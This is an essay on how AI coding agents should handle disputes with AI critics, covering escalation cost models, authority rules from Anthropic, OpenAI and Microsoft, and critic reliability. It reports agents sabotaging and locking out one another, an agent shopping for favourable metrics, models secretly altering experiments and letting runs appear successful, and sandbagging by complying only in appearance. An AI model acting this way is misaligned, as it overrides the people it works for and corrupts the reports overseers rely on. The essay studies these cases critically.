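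In one of their examples, only one of five agents began with the correct answer to an accounting question, while three shared the same wrong answer. The correct agent kept its answer and pointed out another agent's specific error, explaining that "40% of net sales" meant 40% of the sales figure, with no further adjustment. After one round, all five had the right answer. If the correct agent had yielded to the majority, the group might have lost that answer.

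### Two replies about the balance patch

A good rebuttal from the author agent might read as follows. The names and test results are invented.

> You object that two processes can write to the same record because `update_balance` takes no lock. However, `apply_payment` takes the account's lock before calling `update_balance` and releases it only after `update_balance` returns. This happens in lines 88 to 97 of `payments.py`, which were not in the diff you received. I searched the repository for other callers and found none, and I have attached the search command and its output. I also added a test that starts payments of 10 and 20 together on a balance of 100. The balance was 130 in all 1,000 runs, though a test like this can miss a rare collision. I have not added the lock you asked for because a process can't take this kind of lock again while holding it, so the program would hang. I will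 change the patch if you can show me a caller that my search missed, or an order of events in which two processes get past the lock in `apply_payment`. If we still disagree after your next reply, I will send the whole exchange to the maintainer.

A bad one might be:

> Thanks for the review. I checked this carefully and am confident there is no race condition. Locking is handled elsewhere, and all the tests pass. No change is needed.

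The second reply is polite, and everything in it could be true. But the critic can't check "elsewhere", and the tests may never have run two processes at once. The reply also doesn't address the requested lock or say what further evidence would count. Byun and colleagues' labelling model might still mark the main demand as "answered", because the reply states a ground for refusing it. Their labels can show that an author agent responded to a demand, but not whether its evidence is good.

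The first reply could still be wrong. A text search can miss a caller that builds the function's name while the program is running, as a scheduled job might. But the author agent has explained how it searched and what would change its mind, so a critic that knows about such a job can point to it, and the author can then fix the fault.

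## The case for taking the dispute to a human

Escalating a dispute gives the decision to the people who will answer for it. Suppose the critic reads the author agent's rebuttal, reruns the search and still objects. The maintainer of the payments program, who decides what joins the main code, may know nothing about the argument. But if payments later go missing, the maintainer will have to explain why and the company will have to repay its customers, neither of which the agents can do.

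*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent holds only the permissions that every link in the chain of delegation above it also holds. If the maintainer let the author agent write patches but not accept a known risk of losing payments, the author agent can't gain that permission by winning an argument with the critic. Tallam's control system can therefore escalate an action to a human as well as allow or block it, and it records every decision.

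Escalation can also blur responsibility. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks when a model and a human share a decision. If the author agent writes "the critic had some concerns, OK to merge?" and the maintainer approves, it is hard to tell who judged the race condition. The maintainer needs to see the objection and know that the decision is now theirs.

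The argument from accountability doesn't explain why disputes in particular should go to the maintainer, though, since the maintainer is just as accountable for patches on which the two agents agree. Few maintainers could approve every change themselves, so escalating disputes is justified only if a dispute is a good sign that a change needs a person's attention.

### A dispute as a sign of a hard case

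There is some evidence that agents tend to disagree more about cases on which people also disagree. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five agents decide whether to remove each of 1,000 items from a hate-speech collection. All five used the same small model, but each was told to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Several people had already rated each item. The more evenly the agents' votes split, the more the human ratings tended to differ, with a correlation of 0.34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation rose to 0.41 with a measure that also considered how similar the agents' written reasons were.

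The reasons agents give can help show why they disagree. If their reasons differ, they may have read the item differently or lack some context. If their reasons are similar, they may be weighing the same considerations differently, and Wawer and Chudziak suggest sending these cases to a human. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) uses the same categories to choose between deciding, inquiring further and escalating.

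If the patch's critic hasn't seen the calling function, it needs to see that before anyone involves the maintainer. But suppose both agents have read everything and agree that someone might later add a caller that takes no lock. They disagree only about whether to slow down every payment now to guard against that. More evidence about the code won't settle this, because the answer depends on how much risk the company wants to take.

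Content moderation differs greatly from code review, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is hateful, but whether a race condition exists is a matter of fact. The result also complicates the case for escalation, because the agents' disagreement predicted disagreement among humans. The disputes that reach a maintainer may therefore be ones that another maintainer would decide differently.

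### When a human decision is worth its cost

Let q be the probability that the objection is right, given everything the author agent knows. Let M be the cost of leaving a real fault in place, B the cost of breaking sound work, and h the cost of a human decision, including the delay. (M and B are the c_miss and c_break of the earlier cost formula.) If a requested change always repairs a real fault and always breaks sound work, and the human is always right, the expected costs are

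keep the work: qM

change the work: (1 − q)B

escalate: h

Escalating is cheapest when h is less than both of the other costs, which means

h/M < q < 1 − h/B

Below this range the author agent should keep its work, and above it the agent should make the change. The range disappears if h is more than MB/(M + B), because the burden of a human decision then always outweighs its expected benefit.

Suppose that M = 10, B = 4 and h = 2, in hours of engineers' time. The author agent should then escalate when q is between 0.2 and 0.5. To estimate q, suppose that 10% of patches like this one have a fault and that the critic objects to 80% of the faulty ones. It also objects to a share f of the sound ones, which is its false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives

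q = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × f)

| Critic's false alarm rate | q | Cost of keeping | Cost of changing | Cost of escalating | Cheapest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 2 | Change |
| 20% | 0.31 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2 | Escalate |
| 50% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2 | Keep |

The same objection to the same patch can therefore justify any of the three replies, depending on how often the critic objects to sound work. With these figures, escalating is best when this false alarm rate is between about 9% and 36%.

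Escalating is also a fairly safe choice for an author agent that knows little about its critic. Suppose its disputes come equally often from the three critics in the table, and it can't tell them apart. Its average loss per dispute would be 3.7 if it always kept the work, 2.5 if it always changed it, and 2 if it always escalated. An agent that knew which critic it faced could reduce the average to about 1.6.

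These values of q don't include any checks by the author agent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a search for unlocked callers finds nothing for 95% of sound patches and 20% of faulty ones. With the middle critic, a clean search lowers q from 0.31 to about 0.09, so the agent should keep its work. If the search finds an unlocked caller, q rises to about 0.88, and the agent should make the change. Searching first leaves an expected loss of about 0.75, compared with 2 for escalating immediately, so the search is worth doing unless it adds more than 1.25.

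The critic's reaction to the search is also evidence. If critics in this position keep objecting 60% of the time when they are right and 10% of the time when they are wrong, a renewed objection raises q from 0.09 to 0.36, so the author agent should now escalate. If the critic never withdraws an objection, its persistence shouldn't change q.

The author agent can also ask the maintainer for a fact instead of a ruling. The maintainer can answer "Does anything outside this repository call `update_balance`?" in less time than it would take to read the whole exchange. The test for asking is much the same as the test for escalating. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which studies when a program should pay to consult an expert, defines the test as whether the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

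Humans make mistakes too. If the human is wrong with probability e, whichever agent is right, then escalating costs

h + e × (qM + (1 − q)B)

If the human is wrong 10% of the time (e = 0.1), escalating the middle critic's objection has an expected loss of about 2.6, only slightly less than making the change. The agent should then escalate only when q is between about 0.26 and 0.35, rather than between 0.20 and 0.50. If the human is wrong 15% of the time, the agent should not escalate at any q. The case for escalation therefore depends heavily on how well people judge these disputes.

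### The reject option and learning to defer

The rule for a human who is always right dates back to Chow's 1970 work on when a program that sorts inputs into classes should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes Chow's solution, in which the program incurs a fixed penalty each time it declines. The program finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, and declines if that loss is greater than the penalty. For the author agent, the possible answers are "sound" and "faulty", the lowest expected loss is the smaller of qM and (1 − q)B, and the penalty is h.

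Companies may find it hard to decide how many minutes of a maintainer's time a lost payment is worth. Franc and colleagues discuss two ways to avoid assigning a loss to declining a case. A designer can set the highest acceptable average loss on the cases the program answers, and have it decline as few cases as possible. Or the designer can set the share of cases the program must answer, and minimise its losses on those. They proved that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the program declines the cases with the highest expected loss. A maintainer with time for one dispute in ten could therefore ask for the riskiest tenth. Someone would still have to decide how much worse a lost payment is than a hung program.

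*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction. One is ambiguity, which can arise because the available information doesn't determine the answer. For example, the agents might be unable to see whether a program outside the repository calls the patched function, and then further argument about the visible code won't help. The other is novelty, where a case is very different from anything in the model's training data, such as a company's own kind of lock that neither agent has met before. Novelty is more dangerous because the agent's estimate of q is also likely to be poor in an unfamiliar case, and the agent may not notice that it is.

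Chow's fixed penalty for asking doesn't depend on who takes over the decision. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) considers an expert who can be wrong but may have information that the model lacks. "Deferring" there means handing the decision to the expert, which corresponds to escalating here. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the model should hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. A maintainer may know about a scheduled job that appears nowhere in the repository, but be worse than either agent at tracing two processes through thousands of lines of code. A dispute that depends on the scheduled job is worth escalating even if the maintainer is the weaker programmer overall.

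Mozannar and Sontag point out that the hard part is recognising when the expert's extra information would matter without seeing that information. A model can learn this from a record of the expert's past decisions. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), models trained this way were more accurate than models that simply declined some cases, when both handed over the same share of cases. An author agent meeting a maintainer for the first time has no such record and would have to rely on something cruder, such as a list of the subjects the maintainer knows best.

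### How pilots, hospitals and programmers escalate

Under aviation's two-challenge rule, the pilot who isn't flying calls out a problem, such as the aircraft being too low, and takes control if the flying pilot doesn't respond appropriately to two callouts. Flying's *The Human Factor* traces the rule to accidents and research on captains who became incapacitated in ways that weren't obvious. About 25% of copilots would let such a captain continue even a radically unstable landing approach.

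This rule is mainly for cases where someone doesn't respond. The US Army's wording, which KevinMD (2013) quotes, covers a crew member who fails to respond to two challenges in a row. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation says the purpose is to provoke a response and restore communication, ideally after the first call. Applied to agents, the Army's wording would cover an author agent that ignored its critic, but not one that had answered with reasons.

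The medical version is closer to escalation, because the challenger goes to a superior instead of taking over. AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, a guide from a US government health agency, tells team members to voice a concern at least twice. If the outcome is still unacceptable, they should take the concern to a supervisor, and further up the chain of command if necessary, and tell the whole team that they have asked for more input. AHRQ advises reserving the rule for situations where someone may be at high risk of harm.

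In these rules the objector escalates, and a designer could give critics the same right. In one of AHRQ's training examples, however, the person who receives the objection escalates. A care-home resident has just had a tooth out and needs soft food, but Matt, a dietary aide, brings a regular meal. Another aide stops him. Matt replies that the resident's menu card says "regular diet", and the aide repeats what the nurse told her. Matt then takes the tray back and talks to his supervisor. His evidence was real but out of date, and he couldn't have learned that from the card. The delay did little harm. An author agent with a clean search result could be in Matt's position if someone had added a new caller an hour earlier.

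Evidence on whether teaching the rule changes behaviour is mixed. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of oncology staff, cites an earlier experiment in which trainee anaesthetists who learned the rule challenged other doctors more often and more effectively in simulated operations. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) found no such benefit from a broader workshop on speaking up. In that randomised experiment, 35 practising anaesthetists took the 50-minute workshop before a simulated emergency and 36 took it afterwards. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three events where someone should have spoken up. Both experiments measured whether people raised concerns, not whether the concerns were correct or patients did better.

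The tidyverse guide recommends that programmers who can't agree bring in a third colleague. This is advice, not evidence that the resulting code is better, but it suggests that the agents could bring in another agent instead of a human, which would take less human time. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent decides at each step of a task whether to continue or hand over to a stronger model.

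On the earlier figures, asking a stronger model compares very well with asking a human. If the model costs 0.2 to consult and is wrong a quarter of the time, using it to settle the middle critic's objection would cost about 1.7, compared with 2.6 for a human who is wrong one time in ten. This assumes that the 25% error rate holds for disputes, and a model that shares the blind spots of the first two may do much worse on them than it does in general. It also can't be held responsible for the outcome or decide how much risk the company should accept. For a narrow question of fact with modest stakes, though, a third agent may well be the better choice.

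### Agents that misjudge their own chances

The most practical objection to the rule is that it depends on q, which agents may estimate badly. An author agent that is wrongly sure of its patch will set q too low and never escalate.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on decisions with known outcomes, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. There was no critic, so this is evidence about escalation in general. The best policy here is to escalate when the chance of being right is below

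1 − (cost of escalating / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, escalating is the better choice when the agent is less than 75% confident that it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that a constant bias in a model's confidence raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias in the same direction raises it further.

In the main test, the researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was for each type of case, then estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This estimated threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For two other models it was over 100%, meaning they would usually escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, the models' choices implied that they overestimated their own accuracy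 in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. None of the eight models is among the strongest now, but neither size nor design predicted a model's threshold, so newer models need testing too.

Telling GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. Training another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked calculations raised its share to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. But Qwen had learned to do the arithmetic without learning to judge its own accuracy. When it wasn't told how accurate it was, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when a mistake was four times as bad as escalating.

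In a real dispute, nobody gives the author agent a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right, and arguing for longer may not produce one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents became more confident during discussions even when their answers were wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that, in other settings too, Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

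### Fixed triggers

A designer can tell agents to escalate under recognisable conditions, such as when an action is irreversible, a deadlock keeps recurring or safety is at stake, rather than ask them for a probability.

| Trigger | Why the cost rule supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed action is irreversible | Mistakes cost far more than a human decision | Misses serious faults in changes that look easy to undo |
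| The agents still disagree after a set number of exchanges | The evidence they shared has not settled q | Ignores the stakes, and a stubborn critic can force it |
| The objection concerns safety | A missed fault could be very harmful | The agents may disagree about what counts as safety |

The cost rule supports the trigger for irreversible actions most strongly. If M rises to 100 and B to 40 while h stays at 2, the agent should escalate whenever q is between 0.02 and 0.95. That range is so wide that an exact estimate of q hardly matters. The trigger also makes an overconfident agent escalate when it would have put q at 0.01, which is too low for the rule alone to require it.

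Deadlock is a weaker reason to escalate, because two agents can argue for several rounds about the name of a variable, and no maintainer should have to read that. When the stakes justify a human decision, limiting the agents to a few exchanges before escalating probably loses little, since the first round of critique had nearly all the measurable effect in the experiment by Byun and colleagues.

When a safety concern is the trigger for escalation, much depends on who applies it. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that agents consult written rules before every consequential action, then proceed, correct themselves or escalate. They acknowledge that a model can reach different conclusions from the same rules on different runs. In a dispute, an author agent that thinks the race condition doesn't exist can also easily conclude that the objection raises no safety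 matter. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which the language model can propose handing a customer to a person, but ordinary code makes the decision, using a running record of earlier clarifications and requests for a human. Similar code could count the exchanges between an author agent and a critic, and check whether the disputed patch touches a file that handles money.

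A designer can still use the cost rule to choose fixed triggers. Instead of the author agent's confidence, the worked example used the share of patches with faults and the critic's record, both of which a company could estimate from past reviews. The designer can also use these figures to estimate how many disputes a trigger might send to the maintainer. The critic with a 5% false alarm rate objects to 12.5% of all patches, while the one with a 50% rate objects to 53%. If the author agent escalated every objection from the second critic, the maintainer would have to review more than half of all patches.

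## Whether the objecting agent has authority over the work

The cost rule lets the author agent choose between keeping the work, changing it and escalating, but the agent doesn't always have that choice. For example, if a colleague's agent sends the message "Add a lock inside `update_balance`," it is advice, and the author agent may decline it. The same message is an order if it comes from the orchestrator that assigned the patch.

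The author agent has reason to follow advice only to the extent that the advice is likely to be right, but it has reason to follow an order even if it thinks the change is unnecessary, because the sender is entitled to decide what the work should look like. The probability that the objection is right still affects how hard the author agent should argue before complying with an order, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should change the patch.

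Agents may defer to rank when they shouldn't. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports on simulated conversations in which agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. Harmful requests differ from mistaken objections, but the finding suggests that a critic that merely sounds senior could get changes it has no right to demand. An agent therefore needs a way to tell real authority from a confident tone, and the companies that train the models have written rules about this.

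### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Anthropic usually gets the most trust and users the least, though the order isn't strict. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so another AI can be one too. A Claude orchestrator acts as "an operator and/or user" for each of its Claude subagents.

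An orchestrator has authority over its subagents, but not the reverse. A subagent's output has the same status as a search result or a document, so the orchestrator should treat any instructions in it as information rather than commands. Anthropic gives the example of a user who shares an email containing instructions. Claude shouldn't follow them, but it should take into account that the email contains them. Similarly, if a subagent says "add a lock", the orchestrator learns that the subagent thinks the patch needs one.

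Anthropic compares an operator to a fairly trusted manager, whose reasonable instructions an employee would follow without being given reasons. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt it gets. In the web edition of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith apply a similar idea to a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. If an orchestrator is in the position of a user, its subagent should presumably treat its instructions the same way.

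An agent that is neither an operator nor a user has no authority over the work, so Claude needn't follow its instructions. Claude should be courteous to it as long as it is courteous in return, and can treat it with suspicion if it is hostile. This holds even if the other agent is a copy of Claude.

A request to stop carries special weight when it comes from Anthropic. If the company genuinely asks Claude to pause, it wants Claude to comply and state any disagreement, rather than ignore the request or work against it. Pausing rarely does harm, and the ability to pause a model is an important safeguard in case its judgement is bad. Claude should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, so another agent doesn't gain this authority just by claiming to speak for the company.

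Even a critic with no authority may find it easier to get an agent to wait than to get it to take a risk. Anthropic wants Claude to be warier of unverified instructions that loosen its behaviour than of those that make it more cautious. In Anthropic's example, Claude can follow a message that claims to be from the operator and tells it not to swear, because it would do the same for an ordinary user. Applied to code review, this would let an author agent accept "don't merge yet" from a peer with little checking, while "merge without running the tests" would need approval from someone entitled to give it. The disputed lock is harder to classify because it looks cautious but could make the payments program hang.

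### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by their source. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then its system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and defaults that context can override. The model's own earlier messages, tool outputs, and quoted or untrusted text come last and have "no authority". The model should ignore instructions in this material unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to it.

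The Spec's message format has no label for another agent. Each message has one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and the application, not the model, sets the role. An objection's authority can therefore depend on how a programmer connected the two agents. If the critic runs as a tool, its objection arrives as a tool message and has no authority, but the same objection has a user's authority if the programmer puts it in a user message as plain text. This could easily happen by accident, because OpenAI describes the user role as covering both end users' input and "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Marking the objection as quoted or untrusted text would prevent the mistake, much as Claude Code's labels on messages from other sessions do.

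OpenAI also requires an agent that delegates work to make sure that its subagents, and their subagents in turn, stay within the scope its user agreed to. The agent must also make sure they all obey the user's later changes, including requests to stop work.

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. A new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag any disagreement with people's decisions. Another addition forbids the model from getting round a restriction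 by delegating. If a maintainer puts the balance patch on hold, for example, the author agent can't ask a subagent to merge it.

These documents describe intended behaviour. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that OpenAI admits its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so how well they follow it can only be seen in use. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude and its constitution.

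### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. At that time, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

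Suppose a company requires a critic's approval before any patch can be merged into the main code, and the critic won't give it. The author agent should leave the patch unmerged and report that it couldn't finish the task, even if it is sure the critic is wrong.

### What the rules leave open between equals

Under Anthropic's rules, an author agent needn't obey a peer. In its passages on other agents, Anthropic doesn't settle whether the author agent must answer the peer, how long the two should argue, or whether the author agent may merge the patch in the meantime. Anthropic's example is of two agents negotiating for different people, where courtesy without obedience makes sense because those people have opposing interests. An author agent and its critic usually work for the same people, who want any fault found. Anthropic acknowledges that settings with several agents raise new problems,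 and expects to give more detailed guidance.

OpenAI's ranking leaves the same gap, since two agents with no authority over each other can't settle a disagreement by giving orders. It also makes valid criticism easier to dismiss. OpenAI wants its models, in general, to refuse to argue with lower-ranking content about how higher-ranking instructions apply. This protects a model from web pages written to talk it out of its instructions. But a critic sometimes objects because the author agent has misread its instructions. For example, the user may have asked for faster updates to archived accounts only, and the author agent may have changed the function for all accounts. If the author agent dismisses the objection as an attempt to reinterpret its orders, it will miss a real mistake. It would do better to reread the request and, if the wording is unclear, ask the user, which OpenAI also recommends.

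Microsoft's rules on shutdown and on failing a task cover conflicts between a model and the people in charge of it. They can stop an agent from forcing its patch through, but they don't help two agents decide whether the patch has a race condition.

An agent shouldn't ignore an objection just because the objector has no authority over its work. A failing test has no authority either, but an author agent would be foolish to merge a patch that fails one. Anthropic expects Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty. A peer's objection is weaker evidence than a failing test, and how much weaker depends on how often that peer is right.

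### The same objection from four critics

Here is how these rules would apply if different critics told the author agent to add the lock.

| Who objects | What "add a lock" amounts to | What the author agent can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| A peer | Advice | Rebut it and keep the patch |
| A peer whose approval the maintainer requires | Advice about the lock, plus a veto over merging | Rebut it, but leave the patch unmerged until the critic approves or the maintainer decides |
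| The author agent's own subagent | Information | Overrule it, and report the objection along with the work |
| The orchestrator that assigned the patch | An order | Explain the problem, then comply or openly decline |

The peer's veto comes from the maintainer's rule. The peer can block the patch, but it can't dictate what the patch contains unless the maintainer said so. A designer who wants the critic to control the content too has to specify that, as in the review procedure where the author agent must apply the suggested changes after a rejection.

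If the critic is a subagent, the author agent has the most freedom to overrule it and the most opportunity to bury the objection. A peer can often post its comment where people will see it, but a subagent may report only to the agent that created it. If the author agent overrules the subagent and then writes "reviewed, no problems found", the maintainer won't learn of the dispute. The author agent may keep the patch, but its report should include the objection and the reason for rejecting it.

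When the objection comes from an orchestrator, the author agent's response should depend on what the lock would do. If the lock would only waste a little time, the author agent should tell the orchestrator that the caller already holds one, and add the second lock if the orchestrator still wants it. In the harder version of the example, the second lock would make the program hang, and the orchestrator probably doesn't know this. OpenAI advises its models to ask for confirmation before taking an action with serious consequences if the user may have made a mistake, and that makes sense here too. The author agent could add the lock to a separate copy of the code, run the payment test, and send the orchestrator the result showing that the program hangs.

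Even if the orchestrator still wants the lock merged, it shouldn't be able to order anything that the people who set it to work wouldn't allow it to do, because its authority comes from them. Anthropic sets a similar limit on operators, who can't give users more permissions than they have themselves. Tallam's design enforces such a limit through the whole chain of delegation. Unless the maintainer has accepted the risk that payments will hang, the orchestrator can't accept it on the maintainer's behalf. The author agent should send the failed test to the maintainer if it can, and otherwise openly decline to merge the lock.

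An objecting agent may also pass on an order from someone who has authority. Suppose a peer writes, "The maintainer wants a lock here." If the maintainer gave that order, it is binding, but the author agent has only the peer's report of it. The author agent can check by asking the maintainer one short question. If that isn't possible, it can hold the patch without adding the lock, since a delay is easier to recover from than a program that hangs during payments.

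### Three agents with incompatible orders

Sometimes the agents have legitimate orders that conflict. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with several Claude models, running 120 episodes per model. In each episode, three copies of one model had four hours to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed.

All the models quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. Anthropic classified an ending as force if one agent locked the others out, as passivity if all but one agent stopped participating, and as a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Some episodes never reached a settlement.

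With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some of its episodes, and some of Mythos Preview's, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done before the agents agreed to a truce. Anthropic concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

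All three agents could change the shared machine, but nobody had given any of them the right to overrule the others. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it could technically shut the others out, but that doing so could harm "real colleagues". In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents explained their conflicting orders to one another, undid the damage and asked for a human to intervene. This was right, because only the people who gave the orders could decide which language the program should use.

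In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest in which they converted the program into each language, measured how well the versions performed, and let the winner take over. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded gracefully and gave up the tasks their users had set them.

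The losing agents gave up a choice of language that belonged to their users, even though a contest looks much more civilised than sabotage. A user may have chosen Go because the company's engineers know it, and a speed test can't show whether that reason still holds. OpenAI's rules on scope require an agent to keep to the agreed task until the original user or developer approves a change, even one that seems to be in the user's interest. The agents could have run the same contest, sent the results to their users and explained who chose the measures.

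This experiment is about conflicting goals, whereas the dispute over the balance patch is about whether the work is correct, but a dispute can involve both. If one user tells the author agent to make payments as fast as possible, and another tells the critic to reject anything that might lose a payment, the agents may agree on every fact about the code and still disagree about the patch. If they compromise on their own, neither user will have approved the result. Each episode of the experiment also used copies of a single Claude model, so groups of different models might behave differently.

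### Complying in appearance only

An agent that has to follow an order it disagrees with can be tempted to do the job badly. The author agent might add a lock that protects the wrong record, or release it too early, and report "lock added as requested". The orchestrator would then believe that its order had been followed.

Askell and Carlsmith rule out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse response while implying that it is the best Claude can do. If Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It may openly decline all or part of a task, and needn't always give its reasons. They also say Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, and should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with.

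Secretly doing weak work is worse than openly refusing because nobody knows there is anything to correct. If the author agent refuses to add the lock, the orchestrator can explain, insist, or give the job to another agent. But if it adds a useless lock, the orchestrator will rely on protection that isn't there. And if the patch then fails, people may conclude that the critic's idea was bad, even though nobody really tried it.

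Anthropic found transcripts in which models working on AI lab research secretly changed an experiment because they objected to it. One let the run appear successful and admitted the change only when asked directly. Several others made changes without permission but disclosed them. Disclosure lets someone undo the change, but the model has still made a decision that belonged to someone else.

These models objected to the experiment itself, whereas the agent that wrote the balance patch objects only to a technical order. It has less reason to resist, but its resistance could be just as hard to detect, because a badly placed lock looks like an honest mistake. If it complies with the orchestrator, it should make the lock work as well as it can and say that it still disagrees.

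## How often objections from AI critics are right

A peer's objection has no authority behind it, so its weight depends on how reliable the critic is. Studies measure reliability by recall, the share of faults that a critic catches, and by precision, the share of its objections that are valid. A critic that objects to everything has perfect recall, but its precision is only the share of the work that is faulty. The author agent needs to know the critic's precision because that is its starting estimate of q, the probability that the objection is right.

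Precision depends on how much of the work is faulty as well as on the critic. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) had six models review short Python and Java programs. When the models had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they caught about 99% of the faulty programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. Farrag calculated what these rates imply if 30% or 10% of programs are faulty, and the last two rows below extend the calculation.

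| Share of programs that are faulty | Share of objections that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 30% | 12% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 2% | 74% |

The critics are equally good in every row. A better author leaves them fewer faults to catch and more correct programs to reject by mistake, so a larger share of their objections is wrong. Testing the work before review has the same effect. The faults that testing misses are probably also harder for critics to find, which would make an even larger share of their objections wrong.

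### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

OpenAI ran into the trade-off between recall and precision early. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers so that the researchers knew where the faults were. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rank highly.

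CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. It also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than they did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust the length to catch more real bugs or include fewer invented ones, but didn't know which balance was best. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions caught about as many bugs and contained fewer invented ones.

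McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor lowered the rating that much for only 6% of these answers. CriticGPT's objections were therefore worth reading, even though about three quarters of them didn't reveal a serious fault.

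### Newer code reviewers

AI reviewers still did poorly on real code changes in *SWR-Bench* (2025), where the best reviewer's overall F1 score was 19%. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100% only when both are perfect. The researchers read 100 false alarms from one review tool and found that many came from misunderstanding the surrounding code, and another 13% from not knowing the project's conventions. The critic of the balance patch also misunderstood the surrounding code.

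Recall has improved quickly since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewing agent in February 2026 identified the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time, and the best one in July did so 71.9% of the time. Agents did much worse on one company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

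These figures don't show how many of the comments were valid. The July agent made about six comments per change, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The others could have been false alarms, or real faults that nobody had recorded.

Farrag measured how often six models rejected supposedly correct programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models rejected from 1.9% (GLM 5.3 Flash) to 24.8% (GPT-6 Luna) of them. Also asking for an explanation and a fix raised the average from 10.6% to 16.0%. Larger models did better in the two families where Farrag compared sizes. With the longer request, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of these programs and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

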